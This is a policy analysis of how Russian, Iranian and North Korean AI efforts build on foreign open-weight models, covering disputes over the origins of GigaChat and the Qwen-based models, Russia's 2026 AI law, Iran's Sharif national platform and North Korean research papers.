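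Training Alice AI Foundation LLM also took much less compute than repeating Qwen3-235B would have. Monakhova reports in *Яндекс открыл доступ к новой ИИ-модели Alice AI Foundation LLM* that only 3 billion of its parameters are active. If Yandex used 15 trillion tokens, its 2022 cluster could have finished the run in about a month. A year before Yandex's release, Alibaba had released a Qwen model with the same total and active parameter counts, 80 billion and 3 billion. That is a reason to compare the weights, which anyone can do because Yandex published them, but by itself it shows only a similar design.

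### T-pro, Cotype and BerryLM

T-Bank has been open about using Qwen. *T-pro 2.0* (2025) describes two ways of developing Russian models, pretraining mainly on Russian text and adapting multilingual models. T-Bank chose the second because early Russian models lagged behind Qwen and Llama. For the first T-pro, it continued pretraining Qwen-2.5-32B on more than 100 billion tokens. According to the model card for *T-pro-it-1.0*, it then trained the model on another 40 billion tokens of ordinary text and instructions, followed by two rounds of fine-tuning on a billion tokens each.

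T-Bank's two pretraining stages used about 140 billion tokens in total, less than 1 per cent of the 18 trillion Alibaba had used for the original. On 1,000 H100s, Alibaba's pretraining would take about 101 days and T-Bank's about 19 hours. When Alibaba released Qwen3, T-Bank switched to it for T-pro 2.0 and 2.1. A developer that works this way needs a new foreign base model every time it wants to catch up.

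In July 2026, bne IntelliNews reported that the exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe had tested the main Russian models and found that all of them except GigaChat were built on Qwen. The newspaper traced T-pro 2.0 to Qwen3-32B and Cotype to Qwen-2.5-32B. bne IntelliNews did not describe the method, so it is unclear whether the newspaper compared weights, answers or documents. This matters little for most of the models, because other evidence supports the finding. Kuteynikov and Popovets, for example, also trace Cotype to successive generations of Qwen, citing MTS's own engineering blog. The finding for BerryLM lacks such support, so its origin is reported but unconfirmed.

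| Model | Developer | Started from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | Qwen-2.5-32B-base | Yandex's documentation |
| Alice AI LLM | Yandex | Qwen3-235B | Yandex's documentation |
| Alice AI Foundation LLM | Yandex | Random weights | Yandex's statement; weights open to testing |
| T-pro 2.0 and 2.1 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B | Model card for 2.1; newspaper tests of 2.0 |
| Cotype | MTS | Qwen-2.5-32B | MTS's blog; newspaper tests |
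| BerryLM | Wildberries | Qwen, version not reported | Newspaper tests only |
| GigaChat 3 and 3.5 | Sber | Random weights | Sber's statements; weights open to testing |

### GigaChat and the DeepSeek accusation

Sber maintains that it trains GigaChat from random weights, and it has published a good deal to support this. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes how Sber pretrained a small open model, with 20 billion parameters of which 3.3 billion are active, on 9.5 trillion tokens. It also covers where the text came from and how Sber chose a new tokenizer from more than a hundred candidates. The training run comes to about 1.9 × 10^23 operations. The 700 A100s that Sber disclosed before the war could do that in roughly 25 days, so the bank could easily have trained the model on its own hardware.

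Published detail makes a claim more credible, but it can contain mistakes. The paper reports training on 9.5 trillion tokens "across 8k pre-training steps" of about 16 million tokens each, but 8,000 steps of that size would total only 0.13 trillion tokens. Reaching 9.5 trillion would take well over half a million steps, so the developers probably meant that each training text was 8,000 tokens long.

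Sber acknowledges that it borrowed DeepSeek's design for GigaChat 3. *GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview*, a description from Sber's developer account, ai-sage, calls the model "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on Sber's own corpus. Sber borrowed the mixture-of-experts layout, a method of compressing the working memory that a model keeps while it reads, and the practice of training the model to predict several tokens at once. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which followed in July 2026, uses a more efficient form of attention in some layers, which Kuteynikov and Popovets describe as Qwen-style. If Sber's account is right, it relies on the Chinese developers in the weakest way, using their published designs but training its own weights.

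The Moscow Times (2025) reported in January that DeepSeek's code formed the basis of GigaChat MAX, an earlier flagship. But a developer can use the code that defines a model's architecture without using the model's weights, a distinction that news reports have sometimes blurred.

The direct accusation that Sber relabelled DeepSeek's weights comes from *A Study in Large-Scale AI Provenance Fraud and Its National Security Implications* (Duo:Uno, 2025). Its anonymous authors describe themselves as television writers working on a drama about AI. They submitted the piece to the discussion site LessWrong, where moderators rejected it under a rule against work that relies heavily on language models and for falling short of the standard for new contributors.

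Duo:Uno's best evidence that GigaChat 3 Ultra was built on DeepSeek V3 is its configuration file, which labels the architecture "deepseek_v3". They also point out that the models are similar in size. GigaChat has 702 billion parameters, with 36 billion active, and DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, with 37 billion active. But any model that used DeepSeek's published design would carry that label, and the file also shows that GigaChat has 64 layers to DeepSeek's 61 and half as many attention heads (64 to 128), the units that relate tokens to one another. Duo:Uno regard these changes as a disguise. That is possible in principle, but halving the heads would mean cutting up weights in every layer and then retraining the model to repair the damage. Valentin Mamedov, who leads GigaChat's pretraining team, replied on the Russian technology site Habr that Sber had used the architecture "but by no means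 the weights".

The accusers' other arguments are weaker. They find that GigaChat's answers about Russia and Ukraine have a Western slant, and conclude that it must have been built on a foreign model. But the web text for Sber's small open model was 64 per cent English and only 26 per cent Russian, and a model trained from scratch on that mixture could easily pick up the same slant. Duo:Uno also argue that Sber lacked the chips. Training on the chips it disclosed would have taken most of a year, which is slow but possible. Sber has since described training in 8-bit arithmetic, which A100s don't support, so it must have had access to newer hardware by then.

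An independence test could settle most of this. Duo:Uno compared the two models' settings but not their weights, which anyone can download. At one byte per parameter, the two sets of weights take up about 1.4 terabytes together, and a tester can compare them one layer at a time. A clear match would prove the accusation. If there were no match, Sber could still have trained GigaChat on DeepSeek's answers. Its model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra mentions about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text but doesn't name the models that wrote it.

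Sber has also released training checkpoints for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If Sber trained the model from scratch, the first checkpoints should barely be able to produce a sentence. If the earliest published checkpoint already answers questions well, either training started from an existing model or Sber published only the later checkpoints. None of this would settle where GigaChat 2's flagship versions came from, because their weights are closed.

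For now, Sber's account is more credible than the accusation. Its model's design differs from DeepSeek's in ways that would make copying awkward, and publishing copied weights would be a large risk because anyone could compare them with DeepSeek's.

### What Russian training adds

Adapting a foreign model to Russian can make it better at some things and worse at others. The clearest comparison is in *GigaChat Family*, where Sber's developers tested their small open model against Qwen 2.5 and T-lite, a small T-Bank model built on Qwen. All scores are percentages.

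| Test | Qwen 2.5 | T-lite | Sber's small open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions in Russian (RUBQ) | 37.3 | 58.3 | 67.5 |
| General knowledge in Russian (MMLU RU) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 59.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 70.4 | 59.2 | 46.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 85.4 | 79.9 | 32.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 | 73.0 | 41.1 |

T-lite answered far more of the factual questions than Qwen but did worse at mathematics, programming and following instructions. Sber's model did best on Russian facts but much worse at programming. For a bank that wanted a Russian-language coding assistant, adapting Qwen was the better choice at the time.

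The results for larger models are similar. The Moscow Times, citing Sber's technical blog on GigaChat MAX, called Qwen "nearly unusable in Russian". But T-Bank reported that its adaptation of Qwen scored 0.629 on the Russian benchmark MERA, compared with 0.588 for the version of GigaChat Max available at the time. Either Qwen was better at Russian than Sber's blog suggested, or it needed relatively little training to improve. Yandex's additions also helped. LLM Reference reports that YandexGPT 5 Pro outperformed Qwen2.5 32B in 64 per cent of comparisons, so the Qwen model won 36 per cent if there were no ties.

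GigaChat borrowed DeepSeek's design but, by Sber's account, was not built on a foreign model. Sber's model card lists scores on eleven tests for the first GigaChat 3 Ultra, the 3.1 update and DeepSeek V3-0324, a version from March 2025. The first GigaChat averages 60.1 per cent, DeepSeek 64.8 and the update 66.6. GigaChat 3 Ultra was therefore weaker at release than the model it supposedly copied, which counts slightly against the accusation of copying, though clumsy retraining can also damage a copied model.

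The finished GigaChat 3.5 Ultra assistant roughly matched DeepSeek V3.2's, averaging 60.1 to DeepSeek's 61.0. It scored 81.0 per cent to DeepSeek's 78.3 on Russian factual questions, but only 13.5 to 29.2 on command-line tasks. Sber chose the tests, and Novaya Gazeta Europe found that GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks. The scores are still some evidence that Sber can follow a published Chinese design and get similar performance, usually some months after the Chinese developer.

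### The AI law of July 2026

President Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first law on AI models, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, on July 26, 2026. In March, the government had published a much broader draft that covered individual rights, intellectual property and the duties of everyone from model providers to businesses that deploy AI systems. Lawyers, companies and even organisations linked to the government objected that the draft was badly written and gave officials wide new powers without solving the sector's legal problems, according to Kuteynikov and Popovets. By June, lawmakers had replaced it with a narrower bill that dropped the provisions on "trusted" models and the detailed division of liability, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains.

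The law covers "large foundation models", which must have at least 1 billion parameters, suit many different tasks and serve as a basis for other software. The threshold is low, since 1,000 H100s could train a model of that size on 4 trillion tokens in about 17 hours. The European Union's guidelines use training compute instead of parameter count. They presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about twice the estimate for Qwen3-235B.

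From March 1, 2027, the law recognises two categories of domestic model, sovereign and national. In both cases, Russian citizens without a second nationality, or Russian public authorities, must control more than half the votes in the company. The answers and data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The state must also confirm that the model complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government has not yet set a procedure for this. Kuteynikov and Popovets describe a scheme in which accredited laboratories would test a model's answers against a special benchmark and try to get past its safeguards.

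For a model to count as sovereign, a Russian company must control every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may use foreign components with an open-source licence, provided that a Russian company determines the model's essential characteristics. The government will decide which characteristics are essential.

T-pro and Alice AI LLM look like candidates for national status, because Alibaba released their base models under an open licence. Sber and Yandex could seek sovereign status for GigaChat and Alice AI Foundation LLM. Yandex was already presenting the latter as fully sovereign in September, according to Moskva 24's *«Яндекс» разработал собственную языковую модель Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). The criteria that Pepeliaev Group lists do not exclude foreign chips or a foreign architecture, so a sovereign model could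 use DeepSeek's architecture and run on Nvidia chips. The label would still be informative about its weights. If officials enforce the reproducibility rule, Sber would also have to prove the claims its accusers doubt.

The two categories could become valuable because the government may reserve whole sectors for models in either one. Kurbanov and Mikheeva (2026) point out in *Russia adopted its first AI law* that a foreign model already in use in such a sector on March 1, 2027 may stay until September 1, 2032, provided that its data remains in Russia. A bank that already runs Qwen on its own servers would have more than five years to replace it. Natalya Kasperskaya, who heads the software company InfoWatch, argues that the law will entrench Sber and Yandex as a duopoly and leave Russia further behind.

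### Which models Russian businesses use

Russian companies also use foreign models under their original names. The best figures come from Yandex AI Studio, a cloud platform where businesses can choose between Yandex's models and others. Its representatives told the newspaper Kommersant how the tokens processed in the first half of 2026 divided between models, as Meduza reported:

| Model | Share of tokens |
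|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 7.5% |
| Remainder | 3.8% |

The three foreign families together account for 42.2 per cent, and more than four-fifths of that is Chinese. OpenAI is among them even though sanctions keep many Western companies from operating officially in Russia, because a Russian cloud can still run a model whose weights OpenAI has published.

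The true share of tokens from models with foreign origins is probably higher, because Yandex started training some of its "own" models from Qwen weights. If those models produced half of the 54 per cent, the share would rise to 69 per cent, and if they produced all of it, to 96 per cent. Yandex has not published a breakdown, so 42 per cent is best read as a minimum.

Token counts can also overstate the foreign models' share, because a model whose tokenizer suits Russian poorly needs more tokens for the same text. If the foreign models needed 40 per cent more tokens than Yandex's, their 42 per cent of tokens would represent about 34 per cent of the text. Token counts don't measure the number of customers either, since one company processing documents in bulk can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions.

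Demand for Chinese models is growing quickly. Their use on Yandex AI Studio rose more than fivefold in a year, according to the platform's head, Artur Samigullin. On MTS's MWS Cloud, their use was 11 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, so the average monthly rate rose about 22-fold. Qwen led there, followed by GLM from the Chinese company Z.ai and Kimi from Moonshot AI. Cloud.ru, which was part of Sber's group until 2022, reported that its total token consumption had grown 18-fold in less than eight months and that "a significant portion" of the demand was for Chinese models. These growth rates are not enough to determine market share without the starting levels. If use of every model on MWS Cloud also grew 11-fold, the Chinese share there would not have changed.

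Customers choose Chinese models because they are cheaper and can run on infrastructure inside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Meduza adds that the models are easier to pay for than Western services. These commercial reasons don't show that a customer needs Qwen. For some tasks, GigaChat or a Yandex model would do nearly as well.

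The Kremlin sees the preference as a political problem. On December 2, 2026, the official Boris Rapoport told a congress of political consultants that more than half of Russians who use AI rely on foreign models, according to Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026). Rapoport's figure counts people, whereas Yandex's counts tokens, and it may include people who use foreign chatbots over the internet, so it can't be used to estimate open-weight use. The cloud figures leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own servers.

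## Judging Iran's national AI platform from partial evidence

Outsiders can check much less about Iran's national AI platform, the state's main AI project, than about the Russian models. Officials presented the platform at a ceremony in Tehran on March 15, 2025. Most public knowledge of it comes from their speeches, the objections of Iranian critics, and reports of the airstrike that hit its data centre a year later. Downloadable Persian language models are firmer evidence of what Iranian developers can do, but nobody has shown that the platform runs any of them.

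### The strategy behind the platform

In November 2021, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei urged Iran to become one of the world's top ten countries in AI. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, describes the plans that followed. A national roadmap called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and an AI sector worth 12 per cent of GDP by the early 2030s. Reported budgets are far smaller, from about $50 million to $100 million. In January 2025 the National Development Fund agreed to give universities and private research centres another $15.6 million, enough to buy roughly 400 to 500 top GPUs, excluding the cost of servers.

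Responsibility for the programme has also been unsettled. A National AI Organization opened in July 2024, but by March 2025 the semi-official news agency Tasnim was suggesting that the government might dissolve it. Before the organization opened, a council answerable to Khamenei had reviewed 18,000 supporting documents to make sure the project was not "tainted by Western influence".

Sharif University of Technology in Tehran built the platform, which came from the vice-presidency for science and technology under Hossein Afshin, a professor at the university. The United States, the European Union and Britain have sanctioned Sharif over alleged cooperation with military and nuclear organisations, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026).

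### What officials presented in March 2025

The platform was meant to work more like a cloud service than a single chatbot. TV BRICS's *Iran unveils national AI platform to boost tech infrastructure and data security* (2025) quotes a member of the Sharif team on its four layers. The first is a data centre, and the second is software that divides its computing capacity among users. The third connects language models with other applications, and the fourth is a "studio" where businesses, researchers and the public can use the tools.

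Afshin set out a schedule for the following year. Engineers would test the platform for three months, then specialists and companies would get limited access within six months. A beta version would follow in September 2025 and the final release in March 2026, according to *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*, published by CISTC, the vice-presidency's centre for international cooperation.

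Official accounts differ on how many people built the platform. CISTC's *Iran launches national AI platform, smart pathway* credits a team of 100 with finishing it in five months. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* counts 16 faculty members and more than 70 researchers. Hossein Asadi, who represented Sharif in the project, said at the ceremony that nearly 200 people had worked on it in total, according to the Tehran newspaper Farhikhtegan (2025). These figures may cover different groups or periods, and none of them is much evidence of what the team produced.

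### How the platform can be both indigenous and open-source

CISTC describes the platform as developed "entirely using indigenous technologies", but also paraphrases Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the Sharif research institute behind it, as saying that it relies on local tools and open-source software. Both descriptions can be true if "indigenous" refers to the system that Iranian engineers assembled and "open-source" to the parts they started with. For example, the engineers could have written the user interface and scheduling software themselves and used someone else's language model.

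According to Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025), Rabiei said at the ceremony that the platform used no API from any foreign platform and would survive an internet cut because it was connected to the "national internet", a domestic network that can keep running when the government blocks connections abroad. These claims concern where the models run and leave open who trained them. They would also be consistent with the platform running a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a server in Tehran.

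Farhikhtegan reports that the platform used open-source AI models, but doesn't name them. Rabiei said one of the platform's features was that engineers could add a new large language model "such as DeepSeek". This shows that the designers had foreign models in mind, but not that DeepSeek was already installed, so the platform's base models remain unidentified.

Two other details suggest that the platform had no large Iranian model at launch. First, the newspaper reported that the team worked with 390 million tokens of text. It is unclear what the team used the text for. That much could be enough to fine-tune a model, but it is too little to pretrain a competitive one. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 38,000 times as much.

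Second, Afshin used the ceremony to announce the next big project, an entirely Iranian large language model that would reduce the country's reliance on foreign ones. An official promoting technological independence had no reason to invent that reliance, so the remark is fairly strong evidence.

### A launch ceremony is not a working system

The platform's website went offline within hours of the ceremony. Mohammad Mohammadzadeh Ziabari, vice-chair of the AI commission of Iran's computer trade guild, told Farhikhtegan that a Sharif professor eventually supplied a link. It led to a web page where no section worked, and he thought someone could have made it in a day. Sharif's team then changed the link and said the page was only for information.

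Arash Abbasi, a former deputy head of the National AI Organization, said the ceremony had produced only a screenshot. From the screenshot and the officials' descriptions, Abbasi inferred that the team had combined several open-source modules and called the result a national platform. Abbasi also asked what it added, since Iranians could already use similar foreign models for free.

Both critics had reasons to be harsh. The guild represents private companies, and one of its complaints was that the government had given an industrial project to a university. Abbasi had worked for an organisation whose future was in doubt. Neither had been able to inspect the software, so Abbasi's description of its contents is an educated guess. The claim that the website failed is easier to trust, because other people would have noticed the failure and Sharif's explanation largely conceded it.

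The ceremony does not prove that the system worked, as official statements about its hardware show. The vice-presidency first promised a processing centre by April or May. In March 2025, according to CISTC, Afshin said that the latest equipment was installed and that the GPU farm would be running within days. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* later reported that Afshin was still working to bring all the GPUs online and warned of a further slight delay.

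A named model, a public address that outsiders could reach, or an independent test would be much better evidence. So would usage figures from January 2026, when the government disrupted the internet for 21 days during nationwide protests. The platform's designers had promised it would work under those conditions. The final release was due in March, but the war with the United States and Israel began on February 28.

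The public record supports the existence of a prototype that used open-source models, but not any claim about how good it was or how many people used it. Its builders had servers at Sharif and a plausible design, and a bad first day, which many software projects have, doesn't show that the platform was fake.

### Which models Persian developers build on

The table lists the base models of the best-known Persian language models, as described in two studies of Persian AI, *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) and *MELAC* (Farsi, Aghababaloo and colleagues, 2025), and in the paper on PersianLLaMA. The scores are averages from *MELAC*, which tested 41 models on subjects including Iranian law, Persian grammar, proverbs and university entrance exams.

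| Model | Developer | Started from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersianMind | Rostami, Salemi and Dousti | Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 35.1% |
| Maral | Haghiri and Mohrechi | Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 34.7% |
| Dorna | Part AI | Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 45.3% |
| Dorna2 | Part AI | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 47.7% |
| AVA | Moghadam | Llama 3 8B (Meta) | – |
| PersianLLaMA 13B | Two Iranian universities | Llama 2 13B (Meta) | – |
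| PersianLLaMA 7B | Two Iranian universities | Random weights | – |

Most of these bases are American, and one is French. Some newer, smaller projects use Chinese models. *Rezaeian-StatsAI* adapts a Qwen model to teach statistics from University of Tehran lecture notes, and *Jibay 2* (2025) builds a 2-billion-parameter model from Qwen 3. Two small projects can't establish a trend, but they fit Qwen's wider popularity as a base.

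The adaptations have often made the models worse. Dorna scored 45.3 per cent, while the unmodified Llama model it came from scored 48.3. Dorna2 scored 47.7 per cent, and its base model scored 49.5. However, the first Dorna beat its base model by about four points at reading comprehension. Five of the researchers behind this comparison work at Part AI, which developed Dorna, and had no obvious reason to make its models look bad.

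Larger foreign models did far better, even though Iranian developers had not adapted them to Persian. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma 3 27B both averaged about 60 per cent. Iranmanesh and colleagues tested models on 500 everyday questions about Iranian life. The older Gemma 2 27B answered 79 per cent correctly, while AVA, the best Persian model tested, answered 59 per cent correctly. They blame the Persian models' weaker results on machine-translated training data, the models' small size, and a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model how to format its answers but adds little cultural knowledge.

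A model's Persian name is therefore a poor guide to whether a serious Iranian user would choose it. In 2025, a ministry with suitable hardware would have got better answers in Persian by downloading Gemma or Qwen than by using any of the Persian models in these tests. However, government bodies could have private models that score better.

### Persian models trained from scratch

The clearest Iranian example of pretraining from scratch is the 7-billion-parameter version of PersianLLaMA. Its developers came from Iran University of Science and Technology and Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. *PersianLLaMA* (Abbasi, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2023) describes training it for 12 days on two A100s. By the training formula, those chips could process only about 6 billion tokens in that time at 40 per cent utilisation. The Persian web text in the training data alone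 contained 9 billion tokens, so the model may not have been trained on all of it. Llama 3 8B was trained on more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the two chips could have processed.

The team also tried adapting an existing model, which takes much less computing than pretraining and explains why so few others pretrain. For the 13-billion-parameter version, they kept Meta's Llama 2 weights fixed and used a method called LoRA to train a small set of additional weights. This took 70 hours on one A100, about an eighth of the chip time used for the other version, and produced a lower training error, though the two errors aren't strictly comparable because the versions used different text and tokenizers. Bourbour Hosseinbeigi, SeifKashani and colleagues later used several LoRA adapters in *Matina* to fit a model to Persian language and culture.

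Persian text is also scarce, so more GPUs would not remove every obstacle. *Persian-Phi* (2025), another adapted model, used a corpus of 41 billion tokens from more than 800 Persian websites, after filtering out the poor material. Even before filtering, the corpus was less than 0.3 per cent of the size of Llama 3 8B's training text. A developer pretraining a strong Persian model would need a lot of text in other languages, as Sber did for Russian.

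A small project can now train a Persian model from scratch. In September 2026, Sina Meraji released one with 3 billion parameters, trained on 99.6 billion tokens with eight H100s. By the formula, the run would take about a week. Meraji says AI coding agents carried out the training runs under human direction, which suggests that a shortage of experienced engineers matters less for small models than it used to.

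However, the resulting model is no substitute for Qwen. ibnsina-llm's model card, *ibnsina-3b*, reports a score of 32.4 per cent on Persian multiple-choice questions, where guessing would get 25, and advises against using the model for factual questions, mathematics or code. The model is also weak evidence about Iran's hardware, because the card doesn't locate the H100s in Iran and its release notes use Japanese time. Meraji has announced a 30-billion-parameter version, which would be a better test of what Persian pretraining can achieve.

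Other claims give too little detail to use. The whole description of *The community version of FerdowsiLM* is one sentence, which claims pretraining from scratch on more than 250 gigabytes of Persian text but gives no model size or test results. None of these examples is a large, competitive Persian model pretrained from scratch. The published models show that Iranian developers can adapt foreign weights and train small models, and estimates of the country's computing power suggest the same.

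### What the April 2026 strike destroyed

Early on April 6, 2026, an airstrike hit Sharif's Information and Communication Technology Center. The university's president attributed the strike to the United States and Israel, and wrote in an open letter (Sharif University of Technology, 2026) that it had destroyed servers and research data built up over decades. Economics professor Mohammed Vesal told a visiting reporter that all the university's web services were down, according to Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026).

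The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the damaged data centre supported the national AI platform. According to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*, Iranian authorities described one of the damaged or destroyed buildings as an AI centre that housed critical databases. Israel had said it would attack what it called military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. Some 30 universities came under fire during the war, according to Hearst (2026), so the damage to Iranian research went well beyond this project.

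The Boston Globe reported that First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref wrote afterwards, "Iran’s knowledge is not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs." Aref was right about downloaded weights. A strike can erase Sharif's copy of Qwen or Llama without taking the model away from Iran, because other copies are on servers around the world and an engineer may have one on a spare drive.

Downloading the weights again was harder during the war because the government had shut off the internet. The shutdown lasted until late May, although the ceasefire took effect on April 8. The monitoring group NetBlocks called it the longest nationwide shutdown in modern history, according to Rudaw (2026). OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that people in Tehran at times paid around $7.50 per gigabyte, and that the price later fell to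 about $2.25 for 30 gigabytes. Downloading the 140 gigabytes of a 70-billion-parameter model would have cost about $1,050 at the high price and $10.50 at the low one. A government could easily afford either, and it could also exempt its own institutions from the shutdown or bring in the files on a portable drive.

The hardware is much harder to replace. If the strike destroyed 100 top GPUs, for example, replacements would cost $3–4 million before any smuggling premium, and buyers would have to get them past the US embargo. The university could also have lost its own fine-tuned models, Persian training data and setup records, unless staff kept copies elsewhere. Recreating a fine-tuned model may take days if the training examples survive, but staff may need months to collect and check new ones if they don't.

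A June 2026 plan would use private computing capacity to restore the platform's service. Iran News' *Iran to Establish AI Investment Consortium and Two National AI Operators* describes a related effort by the communications ministry to attract private investment in AI infrastructure. But private companies face the same import restrictions as universities, and capacity they use for the platform can't serve their other customers. The plan also needs the same scrutiny as the original launch, since restoring service is much harder than announcing that it will be restored.

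The strike may well have increased Iran's reliance on open-weight models. With fewer GPUs, its developers would be less able to pretrain their own models, but they could still download new releases. Reliance on foreign weights also made the programme easier to rebuild, because the most expensive part of the work had taken place in data centres abroad.

### The claim about closed networks

The Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* reported in May 2026 that Iran had built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and locally designed models, running on closed networks out of outside observers' view. If so, the platform and the published models are only a small part of Iran's use of open weights.

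The newspaper names no source for that sentence. The preceding sentence cites unnamed "analysts", who thought Iran was almost certainly using AI in ways that outsiders could hardly see. The next sentence quotes an anonymous analyst at a large cybersecurity firm, who called the visible activity "the tip of the iceberg". The article later quotes Alex Leslie of Recorded Future, who has studied Iranian AI, on Iran's motives for investing, but those quotations don't identify any models.

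People outside Iran could have learned about a closed network from a hacker or spy who got inside, a former employee, or procurement records that listed the software. The newspaper also analysed about 300 articles from Iranian military journals, which show what researchers were studying but seldom what the armed forces had installed. A cybersecurity firm mostly sees attacks on its customers, and can't easily tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. The newspaper's detailed examples involve hackers using ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on American companies' servers.

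Recorded Future's own reports are more cautious. In 2025 its analysts found that Iranian sources revealed plenty about the country's ambitions but lacked details on specific models. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), published two months after the newspaper article, warned that internet blackouts had left significant gaps in what outsiders knew.

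The claim is still plausible. Officials wanted AI that would work without the global internet, open-weight models meet that need at low cost, and Iranian developers have used them for years. But the unnamed analysts may have based their view on the statements from the March 2025 ceremony, in which case it isn't additional evidence. It is reasonable to say that Iran probably runs open-weight models on closed state networks, but nobody has published the counts needed to support the claim about "much of its AI infrastructure."

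## Judging North Korea's programme from papers and state media

North Korea publishes less about its AI work than Iran does. Iranian developers post model weights that outsiders can test, but there is no sign that any North Korean developer has done so. The evidence is mostly scientific papers, state media reports and interviews with friendly foreign outlets. These show which subjects North Korean researchers study and which foreign methods they know, but seldom what the state uses.

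### The institutions behind the research

North Korea's government opened an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and the institute has belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry since 2021, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*. 38 North is a publication of the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington.

The best-known work comes from Kim Il Sung University in Pyongyang. Its AI institute developed Ryongma, a translation program that covers seven languages and has been available on mobile phones since 2021, The Moscow Times reports. In June 2025 the university announced on its website that the institute wanted to use GPT technology, the kind behind ChatGPT, to replace even intellectual labour, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*.

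Kim Chaek University of Technology trains many of North Korea's engineers. Its students and those of Kim Il Sung University took the top four places in a 2023 contest run by the American company HackerEarth, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. The two universities and the Academy of Sciences, a state research body, account for most of the country's academic links abroad.

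Much less is public about Research Center 227, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the military intelligence service. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* lists it among several new AI units near the universities that train hackers, but qualifies this with "reporting suggests". The centre may draw on what remote IT workers learn at foreign AI firms. An analyst can't credit it with any particular capability without details of its staff or equipment.

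### What the paper count measures

The most cited figure on North Korean AI research is 161 publications from 2017 to 2023, from 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research*. Hyuk Kim found them by searching a database of peer-reviewed literature for about 800 technical terms. That total put the country 145th out of 160. China published about 860,000 in the same period and the United States about 511,000, according to Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow*.

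Some of the search terms were general statistical methods, so not every paper it found is about AI. The search also missed many papers because it left out North Korea's domestic journals. *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략* (Yoon, 2025) lists 19 papers on AI and computer networks, about 15 of them on AI, in the first 2025 issues of three such journals. If each journal has four issues a year, these three alone would publish about 60 AI papers annually, compared with an average of 23 North Korean papers a year in the database.

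The domestic papers are hard to assess because most are one or two pages long. Yoon also points out that North Korea develops military and security technology in secret, so the published work could be well behind the country's best. A laboratory that fine-tuned a downloaded model for the army would have no reason to publish a paper about it.

Papers with foreign co-authors contain more detail, but they can make the North Korean side look stronger than it is. About 70 of the 161 publications involved Chinese partners. In 2017, two North Koreans, a Chinese professor and a scholar at an American university published a method for controlling an electric motor with a small neural network. The Chinese professor had written widely on such motors and was the paper's corresponding author, and Chinese foundations paid for the work. Readers can't tell how much the two North Koreans contributed, although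 one had earned a doctorate at a Chinese university.

The publication date can also be misleading. The UN Security Council banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016, but the same four people had already published a related paper that year with the same funding. As 38 North notes, they may have finished the research before the ban.

### What the researchers build, and from what

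INSS, the South Korean think tank that reported on the North's older chips, has also reviewed the country's research on images and speech. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises the findings. Since the late 1990s, North Korean researchers have developed programs that recognise faces, follow several moving objects at once, synthesise speech and analyse accents. They design the programs to work with little power and little data.

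To judge dependence, an analyst needs to know whether the researchers trained their own weights or adapted someone else's. In some cases, the analyst can tell from the method. In 2019, two researchers at Pyongyang University of Science and Technology and a colleague at George Mason University's campus in South Korea published a study on computer recognition of printed Chinese characters. They used simple classifiers, including one that compares each new character with the most similar stored examples. These methods run on an ordinary computer and have no large pretrained weights to download.

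A January 2025 paper from Kim Il Sung University describes a modified version of YOLO, a published family of models that find objects in pictures, designed to detect small objects better. The work therefore relied on a foreign design, but it is less clear whether it also relied on YOLO's free weights. Most people who use YOLO start from those weights and train further on their own pictures, but a team willing to train for longer could start from random numbers.

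"Target adaptive extreme learning machine for transfer learning", a 2023 paper by Ri Jong Hyok, shows that he understood the principle of transfer learning, which means adapting a model trained for one task to another. 38 North warns that transfer learning could let North Korea receive foreign capability as an electronic file, which export controls on physical goods would miss. But the paper is no evidence that Ri had downloaded a large model, because an extreme learning machine is a very small network, usually with a single hidden layer, that a laptop can train in seconds.

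### A research topic is not a deployed capability

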